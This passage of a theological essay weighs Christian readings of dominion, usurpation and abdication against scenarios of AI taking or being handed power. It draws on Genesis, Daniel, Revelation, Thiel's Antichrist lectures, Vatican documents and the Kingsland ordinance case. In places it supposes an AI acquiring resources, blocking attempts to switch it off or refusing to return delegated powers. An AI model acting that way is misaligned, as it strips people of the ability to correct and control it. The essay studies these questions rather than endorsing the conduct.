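The rule also doesn't predict that AI will escape human control. Aquinas observes that some domestic animals obey people even now, and that people feed fowl to trained falcons. If fallen humans can train a falcon, the Fall doesn't prove that they can't build an obedient AI. A believer could use the rule to interpret a rebellion after it happened, but would have to look to people like Russell for reasons to expect one.

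Aquinas's account of wild animals offers a reply to engineers who object that AI systems misbehave for ordinary reasons. Anyone investigating the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents would look into how the developers trained the agents and why the barriers around them failed, not into sin. Aquinas also accepts an ordinary explanation for why animals attack people. He calls the view that fierce animals were tame and ate plants before the Fall "quite unreasonable", since human sin did not change the nature of animals. A lion mauls a farmer because it is a lion, but Aquinas still counts its refusal to obey as part of the punishment, so the change must have been in the humans.

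So an event can have a natural cause and also be a penalty. The reply is consistent, but if the theological explanation is compatible with every engineering explanation, no finding about AI could count against it, and it gives engineers nothing to do differently.

Augustine's narrower version of the rule may be more useful here than Aquinas's extension, because Russell's machine with its badly written objective isn't disobeying anyone. The people who wrote the objective have failed to do what they themselves wanted, which is close to what Augustine means by being disobedient to oneself. He also says of the first man that, because he was not willing to do what he could, "he now wills to do what he cannot". Augustine was thinking of an easy commandment about fruit, but the sentence would also fit developers who declined to slow down while they could and later wanted to stop and found that they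 couldn't.

### Whether the serpent was an inferior

Christians have long identified the serpent with Satan, partly because Revelation 12:9 calls the devil "that ancient serpent". If the speaker in Eden was a fallen angel, the humans did not obey an inferior, and the reversal of rule seems to disappear. Aquinas says that humans did not rule over angels even before the Fall.

Ansell rejects the identification as a reading of Genesis 3. He finds no evidence in the Bible that Satan fell before humans did. The two Old Testament passages usually cited, in Isaiah 14 and Ezekiel 28, are mock laments for human kings, and the New Testament's references to Satan's fall concern a defeat within human history. Gonzales (2020) disagrees in *Snake or Seraph?*. He thinks the serpent belonged to a higher order than the beasts because it talks, reasons and has moral capacities. He adds that the comparison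 in Genesis 3:1 need not make it a beast, just as Solomon does not class God with idols by calling him greater than all gods. His point about grammar is fair, but his view is harder to reconcile with God's sentence on the serpent, since crawling on its belly and eating dust would be an odd punishment for a creature that was never an animal.

Meredith Kline, whom *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?* also quotes, accepts that Satan was speaking but still sees a reversal of human rule over animals. Kline says the law of God's kingdom put all visible things under human rule. Satan broke that law when he used a snake to challenge the woman, and by debating with it she accepted the breach and yielded to Satan's "usurped authority". For Kline, the reversal lies in her following a visible creature under human rule, whoever was behind it. This reading suits an AI whose owners speak through it, because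 people who think they are deferring to a machine may be obeying a company or a dictator.

If Gonzales is right, the story is about a different mistake, which is trusting a more capable creature that has no authority over humans. Superhuman AI would then resemble the serpent in ability but not in rank, because humans would not have made or ruled the serpent.

### Whether humans still hold dominion

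In another discussion of Genesis, Hess says that the sins of the later chapters do not alter human dominion, citing Genesis 5:1-3 and 9:1-6. The writer of Psalm 8 likewise speaks as though God's grant of dominion still stands, and does not suggest that Adam and Eve lost it by obeying the snake.

A defender of the reversal can reply that humans kept the office of ruler but lost much of their ability to exercise it. When God blesses Noah's family in Genesis 9, he again tells humans to be fruitful and fill the earth, but the Hebrew text omits "subdue" and "rule". He says instead that the animals will fear and dread humans, a poorer response than the willing obedience Aquinas imagines in Eden. Hebrews 2:8 quotes Psalm 8 and then says that we do not yet see everything subject to humanity. Beale also reads Psalm 8 as describing unfinished work, since that work includes stopping "the enemy", whom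 the ancient Aramaic translation identifies with the devil.

The reply saves the reading by making a concession. If humans remained appointed to rule after obeying the serpent, they would presumably remain so after obeying AI, and displaced humans would keep the right to rule without actually ruling. Rabbi Hanina's wordplay is less reassuring for them, because he makes the rule itself depend on merit.

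### Eden and the two test cases

Genesis 3 is a poor match for an AI seizing control, because the serpent uses no force and the humans willingly do what it suggests. Aquinas's rule fits better, because something that should have been subject to humans refuses to obey them. Rashi's note also fits better, because the beast rules the unworthy human without his permission. Both treat the takeover as something humans brought on themselves, but that doesn't fit every individual, since an AI that seized control would also rule the people who had campaigned against building it.

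In the handover case, no AI disobeys anyone, so there is no disobedience from below for Aquinas to explain. But the humans do follow a creature's advice because it looks good to them, as the fruit did to the woman, and they cannot go back afterwards. The ministers who sign whatever the systems prepare resemble the man who stood beside his wife and said nothing. Ansell describes idolatry as giving religious allegiance to created things, which then gain power over the people who gave it. People in the handover case might trust an AI without worshipping it, but its power over them would likewise come from what they had handed to it.

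Taking an inferior's advice is not in itself the fault. WideTorah's *Genesis 1:26* reproduces Rashi's explanation of why God says "let us make man" when he needs no help. In Rashi's reading, God is teaching humility by showing that the greater should consult the smaller and even ask its permission. So a finance ministry does no wrong by asking an AI for a draft budget.

Adam and Eve went wrong when they preferred a creature's word to God's command, but it is not obvious which command people would break by handing rule to an AI. An AI that governs well might never advise anything that God forbids. The only clear candidate for a broken command is Genesis 1:28, if God is ordering humans to rule and not merely allowing them to. Beale records a disagreement among scholars about this. John Walton describes the verse as a blessing that grants a privilege, the grammarian Paul Joüon takes its verbs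 as direct commands, and Gordon Wenham reads it as a command that includes a promise of help. If it is a command, people who let AI govern in their place are disobeying God even when all its advice is sound. If it is only a blessing, they have given away a gift, which may be foolish or ungrateful but does not repeat what Adam and Eve did.

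## Displacement as usurpation

Athaliah is one of the clearest usurpers in the Bible. In 2 Kings 11, after her son the king of Judah dies, she kills the royal family and rules for six years, until a priest brings out her one surviving grandson, Joash, and crowns him. Usurpation requires a rightful holder (here Joash), a taker with no title, and an act of taking. The word does not apply if any of these is missing, as when a king gives up his crown or dies in an accident.

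When AI displaces humans from rule, humanity is the rightful ruler, on the basis of Genesis 1. The usurper is harder to identify, and could be the AI itself, the people who own it, or a spiritual power at work behind them. Writers who speak of usurpation don't always say which they mean, though the accusations are very different. If the owners are the usurpers, some humans still rule and the rest have lost their share, whereas no human rules if the usurper is the AI.

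### Southern Baptist statements from 2019 to 2025

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. In April 2019 its Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released an Evangelical Statement of Principles on AI, with endorsements from about 65 evangelical leaders. Article 1, quoted in Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), denies that any part of creation, including technology, should ever "be used to usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God has entrusted to humanity alone.

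The words "be used to" matter because someone who uses a technology to usurp is the usurper, and the technology is only the means, as a forged will is the means of stealing an estate. Article 3 fits this reading, since it says that technology "is not a moral agent" and that God will judge only humans, both for what they do and for what their tools do.

Article 1 also says "should", so it forbids something that could happen. Article 12, by contrast, says that nothing humans create will be able "to supplant humanity as His image-bearers". Together the articles imply that people could lose their rule and still bear God's image, which would be hard to explain if the image simply consisted in ruling.

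Tripp Parker, a machine-learning leader at Amazon who reviewed the Statement before its release, told Christianity Today that it was somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the work of developing AI. This weakness matters because if AI can't sin, any usurping must be the work of people, who can, and the developers are obvious candidates.

The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a resolution that delegates passed in New Orleans in June 2023, partly fills the gap. It says that the Fall has affected how people develop and use these tools, and it tells users not to exploit others for "unjust gain or the accumulation of power". The word "usurp" appears again, but here it refers to God's rule, which no technology "will ever be able to usurp". Believers may find that comforting, but it doesn't settle whether humans will keep their own position, because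 God could remain sovereign even if AI displaced the humans who rule on his behalf.

In 2025 the commission published a guide for churches, *The Work of Our Hands*. The 2019 Statement had denied that the use of AI is morally neutral. The guide says the tools aren't neutral either, because they push people towards efficiency and convenience whatever the user intends. Its principles drop "usurp" but keep "subvert", warning against AI as a means to "subvert the human calling" to shape the world. Most of its examples are small and domestic. It advises a pastor against letting AI write his sermons, and a church member against using a chatbot for counselling, since each would replace something that people have a calling to do for one another. It is less concerned about AI in office administration. None of these examples involves a seizure of power, and the people in them are mostly tired or short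 of staff.

### The axe and the one who swings it

Isaiah 10:15 seems to fit a tool that claims mastery over its user. The prophet asks whether an axe can boast over the person who chops with it, or whether a staff can lift someone who is not made of wood. If the verse is applied to AI, humans hold the axe, and a machine ruling them would be as absurd as a staff lifting the person who holds it.

In Isaiah, however, God holds the axe, and the axe is the king of Assyria. God has sent him to punish Israel, but the king thinks he won his victories by his own strength. Isaiah insults him by calling him a tool, and the insult works because the king, unlike an actual axe, has opinions about himself. *Image and Artifact*, a Christian statement on AI in 24 articles, says that "A tool does nothing of itself". If that is true of AI, the verse's rebuke can apply only to the people who use AI.

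The Assyrian king also has plans of his own. God sends him to plunder one nation, but he intends to destroy many more (verse 7). He resembles Russell's machine more closely than a hatchet does, because he is an instrument whose aims differ from its user's. But God stays in control of the king and punishes him as soon as the work is finished, whereas humans have no assurance that they could keep such control over AI.

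The passage also counts against treating an AI's success as a sign that God has given it the right to rule, because God sends the Assyrian and still holds him guilty. In Jeremiah 27, however, God gives the surrounding nations and "even the wild animals of the field" to Nebuchadnezzar of Babylon, and threatens any nation that refuses to serve him. While this lasts, a foreign conqueror holds something very like the grant in Genesis 1, and resisting him is disobedience. So God may or may not have given a conqueror the right to rule, and the conqueror's success doesn't show which. Judah had the prophet Jeremiah to tell it, but a rival prophet, Hananiah, told it the opposite.

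### Beasts that hold dominion

Daniel 7 reverses the dominion order. Daniel dreams of four beasts that rise from the sea: a lion with eagle's wings, a bear, a four-headed leopard, and an unnamed creature with iron teeth and ten horns. The beasts have dominion, and the fourth tramples whatever it has not eaten. Then God sits in judgment. The fourth beast dies, the others lose their dominion but live for a while, and God gives an everlasting kingdom to "one like a son of man", an Aramaic phrase for someone who looks human. Christians identify this figure with Jesus. Other readers see him as an angel or a symbol of Israel, since later in the chapter the kingdom goes to "the people of the holy ones".

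An angel tells Daniel that the beasts in his dream are kings, so they represent people who rule like animals, not a rival species. The dream is still attractive to anyone worried about displacement, because the beasts' rule is temporary and a human figure gets the dominion back. But a modern reader who sees AI in the fourth beast has replaced a human empire with a machine, and should at least consider whether the company or state that owns the machine would be a better match.

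Revelation 13 comes closer to AI because it includes something people have made. A beast rises from the sea with parts of all Daniel's animals, and the dragon, who is the devil, gives it his throne. A second beast tells people to make an image of the first, then gives the image breath so that it can speak and can have anyone who won't worship it put to death (verses 14 and 15). Nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark.

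In *Tools, Not Taskmasters*, the blogger pastormiles, who builds AI products, sees a parallel to the talking image in people forming images from silicon and giving them something that resembles breath. He treats the image as the end point of a process in which systems manage people instead of serving them, and asks whether developers are building towards it or away from it.

The image is an odd choice of usurper, though, because it stands at the bottom of a chain of command, below two beasts and a dragon, and someone else supplies its voice. Historical scholars generally connect the chapter with Rome and emperor worship, and talking statues were a known trick in the ancient world. The second-century satirist Lucian describes a prophet who made a snake-god speak by having an assistant talk through a tube of cranes' windpipes, so worshippers who obeyed the snake were obeying the man behind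 it. Revelation therefore supports a warning about whoever speaks through AI better than one about AI that acts for itself.

Michael Paulus, a scholar of information studies, gives a reason not to read such visions as forecasts. "Apocalypse" originally meant the uncovering of something hidden, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, Paulus (2022) complains that people who connect AI with apocalypse mostly think only of the end of the world. He treats the robots of Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", as apocalyptic in the older sense because they exposed what mass production was already doing to people. He is also more hopeful than the bloggers and thinks artificial agents may have a part in God's new creation.

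Past predictions support his caution. According to The Lamp, a Catholic magazine, Christians have identified Attila the Hun, the emperor Frederick II, the papacy and Napoleon, among others, as the Antichrist, the great enemy of Christ in the last days. The world did not end after any of these identifications. This suggests that people find it very easy to identify an Antichrist, though it doesn't prove that the next identification will be wrong.

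### Peter Thiel's opposite charge

The investor Peter Thiel thinks the usurper will come to power by opposing AI. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance and data analysis to governments. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. According to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, he defines the Antichrist as "an evil king or tyrant or anti-messiah who appears in the end times" and more or less equates him with a one-world state. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him as saying that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

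Thiel argues, roughly, that the Antichrist keeps people frightened of nuclear weapons, climate change and AI by talking constantly about Armageddon. The Antichrist then offers "peace and safety", a phrase from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where Paul says that sudden destruction comes upon people who are saying it. To get this safety, countries accept a world government strong enough to stop dangerous research, and the Antichrist takes it over. Thiel calls the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel considers such people naive and unaware of whom they are helping.

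This worry is reasonable if the Antichrist is left out of it. Some authority would have to inspect computing facilities in every country, and punish governments that refused, to prevent anyone from building superhuman AI. Whoever held that authority might be reluctant to give it up. People defending human dominion against machines could end up under a human tyrant, who would be a usurper by any definition.

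But the worry applies just as much to those who would own the superhuman AI. Thiel hopes that the United States will act as the *katechon*, the unnamed figure in 2 Thessalonians 2 who restrains the lawless one. He also says that anything too weak to become the Antichrist would probably make a poor katechon, and that America is the natural candidate for both roles. By that reasoning, a company with an AI capable of defending the world against tyranny would be another candidate for both.

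Critics have noticed that the theory suits Thiel's interests. Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist a composite of "everyone who would constrain his portfolio". That is a reason for suspicion, though the theory could still be true. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that if people who support regulation are serving the Antichrist, nobody can ask whether a particular rule is a good one. A law requiring an outside audit of an AI model is very different from a world state, but Thiel's scheme makes it hard to judge how different.

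Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* asks why the Antichrist would want to stop technology. To persuade people that he could do anything Jesus did, he would need the most powerful tools available, and another breakthrough might strengthen him. Thiel would answer that the Antichrist uses technology to gain power and then halts progress that might threaten it. This isn't absurd, since established firms and governments do sometimes try to block newcomers. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that Palantir's own technology could be useful to the Antichrist in his rise.

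Thiel's use of Revelation has a similar weakness. According to Reason, he connects the mark of the beast in 13:16-17 with financial surveillance and the difficulty of hiding money from the tax authorities. But in the two verses before that, the beast's regime relies on an artificial image that talks to enforce worship, so its ruler doesn't seem opposed to invention.

In July 2026, Thiel and Sam Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, a conservative religious journal. The essay argues that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times. David Gibson of Fordham University thinks they misread Benedict, who was writing about the future of the church and gave no timeline for the end, according to a summary of Gibson's analysis in Relevant's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* (2026). In lectures in Nashville on 28 September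 and 5 October, Thiel accused Barack Obama and Leo XIV of using public fear of AI to gain popularity, according to The Insider's *Техномиллиардер Питер Тиль прочитал новые лекции об Антихристе* (2026), a Russian-language report based on recordings that Politico obtained.

### Whether something without a will can usurp

Only something with a will can usurp. A sea that drowns a king ends his reign without usurping it. If AI has no will, it may likewise be able to displace humans, but it can't usurp their place. This objection is especially awkward for Christian writers, since many of those who speak of usurpation also insist that AI has no will. *Image and Artifact* says that machines cannot sin, obey or bear guilt, and pastormiles says that an AI can no more be possessed by a demon than a spreadsheet can.

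pastormiles replies that one should judge a system by its function. He takes his pattern of usurpation from Isaiah 14, where a speaker whom he identifies as Lucifer says "I will" five times and means to set his throne above the stars of God. He accepts that such a project needs a will, but argues that a machine without one can still do the project's work. The test is whether a system extends people's capacity to rule creation or transfers rule over people to the system and its controllers. A small business owner who builds software with AI passes. A system that scores citizens for compliance fails, as does one that replaces workers so that its owners can keep the gains.

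It is a useful test of harm but not of usurpation. pastormiles worries about the five to seven companies that, by his count, control the leading AI models, yet he says he is not accusing any company or leader of consciously pursuing domination. His account therefore doesn't require any human or machine to intend to take anything. A long drought, which is not a usurper, can also leave people dependent on whoever owns the wells.

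Still, a capable AI may be less like the sea than the objection implies. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. It doesn't know whose nest it is in and bears no guilt, but its behaviour is directed at a goal, and it ends up in a place that belonged to others. An AI that acquired resources and blocked attempts to switch it off would be doing much the same, whether or not it had an inner life. One could call that usurpation in a thin sense, but the cuckoo doesn't deserve blame as Athaliah did, and without blame the term means little more than that the wrong party is in charge.

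The AI's owners are easier to accuse of usurpation than the AI itself, because nobody doubts that they have wills. If humankind holds dominion jointly, a few people who used AI to rule everyone else would be taking what belonged to all humans, and the 2019 Statement's phrase "be used to" applies directly to them. But most humans would then have lost their rule to other humans, not to AI, as has happened many times before. If the owners also lost control of the AI, they would be among the displaced, and even if their recklessness had let the AI take over, they would not be the usurpers.

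A spiritual power acting through an AI would supply the will to usurp that the AI itself lacks. In 2014 Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Some Christians would take this more literally than he presumably meant it, while others look for such powers in institutions. But an AI with a demon behind it might behave exactly like one with a badly written objective, so only people who already believed that the devil wants humanity's place would be convinced that a demon was behind a takeover.

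### Seizure, handover and the regent who stays on

When an AI seizes power, humans hold the title to rule and lose their rule by force. The charge of usurpation fits if someone sent the AI to seize power, or if something without moral responsibility, such as a cuckoo taking over a nest, can be a usurper. The charge holds even if the AI then governs kindly.

"Usurp" fits the handover case badly, because humans give their decisions away and nobody takes them. "Subvert", the other verb in Article 1, fits better, since people can subvert an arrangement without anyone taking over the vacant role.

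A defender of the charge might compare the AI to a regent, who governs lawfully while the king is a child but becomes a usurper if he refuses to hand over the throne when the king comes of age and asks for it. Similarly, an AI that had received its powers properly would become a usurper once it refused to return them. That could happen in some versions of the handover. In the version where people cannot take the decisions back because no one remembers how to make them, the AI never has to refuse, and might even be willing to step down.

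Vladimir Solovyov, the Russian philosopher on whom Thiel relies, imagined a usurper whom almost everyone welcomes. In his *Short Story of the Antichrist* (1900), a gifted humanitarian becomes ruler of the world after writing a bestseller called *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*. He offers Catholics a restored papacy, the Orthodox a centre for their theology and Protestants an institute for biblical research, and most of them accept. Then an old man called John asks him what he believes about Christ, and he cannot answer. His rule is generous and popular, but it is still a usurpation because he wants Christ's place, which the people who accept his gifts have no power to give him.

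The best argument for calling a handover usurpation may be that humanity holds its rule on God's behalf and so cannot give it away, just as a steward who signs over an estate gives the recipient no title to it. But Solovyov's emperor knows that he wants Christ's place, and tells himself that he is the final saviour for whom Christ only prepared the way. The AI in the handover case makes no such claim. It drafts the budgets that ministers ask for, and the ministers are at fault if they sign over power that was never theirs to give.

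## Displacement as abdication

If a minister does wrong by signing whatever an AI puts in front of him, the wrong is abdication, because he gives up authority he had a duty to keep and takes nothing from anyone. The charge is against humans, so it can hold even if the AI has no will and never disobeys anyone.

Kings have sometimes abdicated properly, as Edward VIII of Britain did in December 1936, when Parliament passed an act to release him and his brother became king at once. Humans would have a weaker case for giving up their rule over the earth, because they hold it on God's behalf and God hasn't released them. This argument depends on reading Genesis 1:28 as a command and not only a blessing.

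### Delegation and where it ends

All rulers delegate. In Exodus 18, Moses hears the Israelites' disputes from morning until evening, and his father-in-law Jethro warns that he will wear himself out. On Jethro's advice, Moses appoints judges who settle the small cases and bring him the hard ones. He hasn't abdicated, because he can dismiss a judge, the hard cases keep him informed about the judges' work, and he still answers to God for the people.

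The same three tests apply to any grant of power: whether the giver can take it back, whether someone competent supervises its use, and whether anyone is still accountable for the results. A grant is delegation if it passes all three and abdication if it fails all three, and much of real government falls in between.

A grant has to be revocable in practice as well as in law. Shakespeare's King Lear divides his kingdom between two of his daughters but keeps the title of king and a hundred knights. The daughters soon decide he doesn't need the knights, and he can't make them change their minds. Ministers who had legal authority over an AI but couldn't do without it would be in much the same position.

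Kingsland, a Georgia city of some 20,000 people, shows how far a government can go in handing its work to AI without ever deciding to. After a public records request, its city manager, Lee Spell, released 1,974 of his ChatGPT sessions to the journalist Steven Hsieh, who describes them in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Spell started with a free account in November 2023. By the spring of 2025 he was using ChatGPT almost every weekday, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. That October he asked it for an ordinance on water backflow in a single sentence. ChatGPT offered a "fully formatted ordinance", and 40 seconds later he typed "yes". He also accepted its offers of a fee resolution and an implementation guide, and two weeks later the council approved the package almost word for word.

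On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT another county's draft rules for data centres and asked for a Kingsland version. The council passed it 3–0 in March 2026, after one member said whoever put it together had done "really good work". The ordinance mentioned a Heavy Industrial district that Kingsland reportedly doesn't have. It also let the city manager approve alternatives to the required cooling system, a power Kingsland usually gives to its planning commission or council. In April, Emily Floore, who runs a local river conservation group, told Spell that the council had skipped a public hearing required by state law. Spell told Transformer that the law may not have required one. On 11 May, the council rescinded the ordinance 4–0.

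Kingsland delegated carelessly but did not abdicate. The council took the ordinance back within two months, and Spell answered for it with a public apology, although ChatGPT drafted the apology too and he asked the chatbot whether the text looked "AI created". Human review was the weak point. Spell told Transformer that every ordinance gets it, but the water superintendent, who had read the backflow ordinance before the vote, didn't recognise one of its fees and thought another was a mistake.

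Officials in Palm Coast, Florida, were quicker to object. On 8 June 2026 the mayor, Mike Norris, sent his staff an AI-written plan for budget cuts. He warned that the AI lacked information about the city's stormwater fee, according to 93.1 Coast Country's *Palm Coast Mayor Drafts AI-Generated Budget Cut Framework*. Council member Theresa Pontieri rejected the plan in remarks in FlaglerLive's *Palm Coast Council's Pontieri*. The plan proposed merging the finance and procurement departments, which the city had already merged. In both places, local people could find fault with the drafts because they had knowledge of the city that the AI lacked. Superhuman AI would make fewer such mistakes, and a council that never found any would have little reason to keep checking.

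Suppose another city goes further with its budget:

- In 2027 the finance director writes the budget and asks an AI to look for errors.
- By 2030 the AI writes the draft. The director spends three weeks on it and changes a good deal.
- By 2034 her successor reads only the summary, and the council passes the draft without amendment.
- In 2037 the council rules that the AI's budget takes effect every July unless councillors vote to stop it.
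- In 2045 the last employee who has ever built a budget retires.

Delegation ends in 2045, because from then on the council can dismiss the AI only by leaving the city without a budget. The change comes when the employee retires, and nobody votes on it. Supervision had lapsed by 2034, but the council could have restored it by paying someone to read the draft properly. When the AI starts to decide in 2037, the council can still repeal the rule that lets it and have its own staff write the next budget. After 2045, councillors still face the voters, but they can't explain the figures they are answering for.

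### The bramble and the king

In Judges 8 the Israelites ask Gideon to rule them after he defeats the Midianites. He declines, saying that God rules them. After his death his son Abimelech kills nearly all of his seventy brothers, and the lords of Shechem crown him. Jotham, the youngest brother, escapes and shouts a fable at them from a mountain. The trees want a king, but the olive won't give up its oil, the fig its fruit or the vine its wine. So they ask the bramble, which has almost no shade but invites them to shelter in it, and threatens to burn the cedars of Lebanon if their offer is not sincere. Three years later Abimelech burns about a thousand people of Shechem alive in their tower.

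The able trees have respectable reasons for declining to rule, as a good surgeon might for staying off the hospital's budget committee. If enough capable people prefer their own work to governing, they may be glad to leave governing to a machine. The fable is less useful as a warning about the machine itself, because the bramble promises shade it can't provide, whereas the AI in the handover case does govern well. Anyone who objects to that AI has to argue that capable people should govern even if the AI would do it better.

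The book of Judges ends with a complaint that Israel had no king and that everyone did what was right in their own eyes. Stephen Carradini, who teaches technical communication at Arizona State University, applies the verse to the AI industry in his 2025 Christianity Today article *In Those Days, There Was No King Over AI*. By "king" he means a regulator or a national law. He criticizes companies such as OpenAI for calling for regulation and then balking at actual proposals. One such proposal was a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally responsible for rare catastrophes. The governor vetoed it. Carradini also rejects the idea that a technology will be built because it can be, and writes that nobody has "a mandate to pursue AI".

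Carradini includes users in the charge, and himself among them. During a drought, his laboratory built a chatbot to answer Arizonans' questions about water, using technology that itself consumes water. One huge data centre in the state can use 1.25 million gallons a day, while the bot had used about 35 gallons in all. He judged that use worthwhile, though some of his neighbours disagree. He would close the bot if current ways of gathering training data turned out to be illegal. He mostly advises people to weigh the effect on their neighbours before they use or build AI. That is sensible, but a conscientious company that decides for itself is still doing what is right in its own eyes, and by Carradini's own diagnosis someone needs the authority to stop the others.

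In 1 Samuel 8 the Israelites do ask for such an authority. Samuel is old and his sons, whom he has made judges, take bribes, so the elders have a real grievance. They want a king to judge them and fight their battles, as the other nations have. God tells Samuel that the people have rejected God's kingship, not Samuel, and has him warn them that a king will take their sons for his chariots, their daughters for his kitchens, their best fields, and a tenth of their grain and flocks. He says they will become the king's slaves, and God will not answer when they cry out. They insist, and God tells Samuel to give them a king.

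Most of Samuel's warning about kings in 1 Samuel 8 concerns conscription and taxes, which an AI might keep low. But God complains of being rejected before Samuel lists what a king will take, so the complaint would also apply to a competent king who demanded little. God later chooses Saul and then David, however, so one could argue that an AI government, like the monarchy, might begin as a mistake and still receive God's approval. The law of the king in Deuteronomy 17 makes that harder to believe, because it requires the king to be an Israelite and not a foreigner, and an AI would be about as foreign as a ruler could be.

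Samuel was also too pessimistic about getting rid of a king. In 1 Kings 12, when Solomon's son Rehoboam refuses to lighten the people's burden, ten tribes break away and stone the official in charge of forced labour. They could do this because a king needs people to work and fight for him. The state in the handover case doesn't, so losing ten tribes would have little effect on it.

### Catholic warnings about slavery to products

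In his first encyclical, *Redemptor Hominis* (1979), Pope John Paul II wrote about humans losing their rule to the things they make. He asked why the power God gave humans to subdue the earth now turns against them. He was thinking of weapons, pollution and consumer society, and he noticed that people most fear the products that contain "a special share" of their genius.

John Paul defines dominion over the visible world as "the priority of ethics over technology", the primacy of persons over things and the superiority of spirit over matter. By this definition, people can gain control over nature while losing dominion. He fears that this is happening through the economy, the media and the way societies organise themselves, often too subtly for anyone to notice. He insists that man "cannot relinquish himself or the place in the visible world that belongs to him". "Cannot" here has to mean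 "may not", since warning people against something impossible would be pointless.

The handover case tests John Paul's definition. A defender might say that an AI that draws up scrupulously ethical budgets serves people and so respects their primacy. John Paul answers with his distinction between "having more" and "being more". People in the handover case have more than their grandparents did, but they are less than their grandparents were if taking responsibility is part of being a mature person. An unbeliever could accept that argument too. The encyclical adds that God gave humans their place, so they are not free to trade it for comfort.

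The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) warns that human control over AI systems that learn by themselves "may effectively diminish" (para. 45). If human labour loses its economic value, it expects "a world of humanity enslaved to efficiency" (para. 68). It also holds that only persons are moral agents, so those who follow an AI's results remain responsible for "the power they have delegated" (para. 46).

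When Edward VIII abdicated, his brother took on the blame for later decisions along with the duties. According to the Vatican, an AI cannot take on blame, so humans who abdicated to one would still be at fault for decisions they no longer made or understood. They might be unable to answer for those decisions, just as a guardian who has lost track of a child is still responsible for the child but cannot say what happened. The Vatican also concedes that it becomes hard to identify who is responsible when nobody can follow how a system reached its result (para. 44).

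The Vatican is firmest about medicine, where it says decisions on treatment "should never be delegated to AI" (para. 74). It urges only caution about algorithms that judge people by their past behaviour (para. 94). Near the end of the document, it quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says that a man who makes an idol is better than the idol because he has life; Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) reproduces the passage. Israel at least gave its government to another human being, but on the Vatican's view, people who gave theirs to an AI would be handing it to something beneath them, however clever it was.

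Leo XIV takes up the same danger in *Magnifica Humanitas*, writing about handing judgment to algorithms (para. 103) and about political abdication (para. 106). The second concern is broader, since a parliament could abdicate without letting an AI decide anything if it left the rules for AI to the companies that sell it.

### Restraint as a failure to rule

Jake Dell, a Congregational pastor in Connecticut, thinks Leo is the one taking dominion away from people. In *Whose Dominion?*, his response in American Reformer, he calls the encyclical's demand for "shared standards of social justice" in AI a "power grab". He argues that it would take a tool of dominion from the people who most need it, including town councils resisting housing mandates and conservative pastors in progressive denominations. Dell doesn't use the word "abdication", but his argument suggests that if God gave people the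 earth to rule and AI helps them rule it, those who let a pope or a regulator keep AI from them are neglecting their duty.

Dell expects power to pass to whoever writes the AI's prompts, not to the AI. He wants the people at the town meeting to write them, and "Not the unelected city manager." Kingsland supports his worry, because its unelected city manager, Spell, did write the prompts. But Spell was hardly directing ChatGPT when it proposed the next document and he said yes, even though he had typed the first sentence. A town meeting could agree just as quickly, so having it write the prompts would not guarantee that it directs the AI.

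Dell also assumes that AI will stay weaker than people. He adapts Psalm 8 to suggest that AI, as something "a little less than man", could be a jewel in the human crown, but superhuman AI would not be less than man at the things ruling requires. His view of who should hold dominion is also narrow. He would entrust AI to a "covenant people" and denies that there is one human family, but in Genesis 1 God gives dominion before any covenant people exists.

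The charge is stronger without the covenant. If AI could cure diseases, a government that banned it might resemble the servant in the parable who buried his master's money. But burying the money is a different fault from giving it away. A government that declines to build AI can change its mind the next year, and it answers to voters in the meantime. It would come close to abdicating only if it handed the decision to a world authority it could never leave, which is roughly what Thiel fears.

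Refusing some machines can be a way of ruling. *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* (The New Atlantis, spring 2025) argues for stewardship as a middle course between enslaving AI and worshipping it. On this view, people who treat lifelike machines as slaves will coarsen themselves, as Thomas Jefferson thought the children of slaveholders did. People who worship AI, which in the essay's sense includes giving it most of their attention, hand themselves over to it. A steward uses AI as a tool, much as early humans domesticated the wolf, and refuses lifelike androids and brain implants that would turn people into cyborgs.

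These limits depend on how closely machines resemble or merge with people, which is a poor guide to how much power they hold. The limits would allow an AI that allocates a city's money and never pretends to be anyone's friend, though such an AI matters more to human rule than a robot with a face. The essayist's approved examples are a household robot that does laundry, a tutor and a guidance system for electricians, none of which governs people. In the handover case, stewardship would also need a rule about which decisions humans must keep, like the Vatican's rule for medicine.

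### When nobody chose the outcome

Edward VIII abdicated by signing a document, but nobody signs one in gradual disempowerment. It seems odd to accuse people of giving up their rule when none of them decided to.

People can give up a responsibility by neglecting it. In 1 Samuel 3, God condemns the priest Eli because he knew his sons were abusing their position and did not restrain them. Eli had rebuked them and never decided to let them do as they liked with the sanctuary, but he was still responsible for it.

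Leviticus 4 extends this sort of fault to a whole community, when all Israel does wrong without realising it. Once the wrong comes to light, the elders lay their hands on a bull on everyone's behalf and a priest offers it. The community must respond once it knows, even if no individual chose the wrong. John Paul similarly allows that people may end up enslaved to their products "contrary to the intentions" of those who led the way, and he still calls on them to take responsibility. By that standard, anyone who has read Kulveit and colleagues can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

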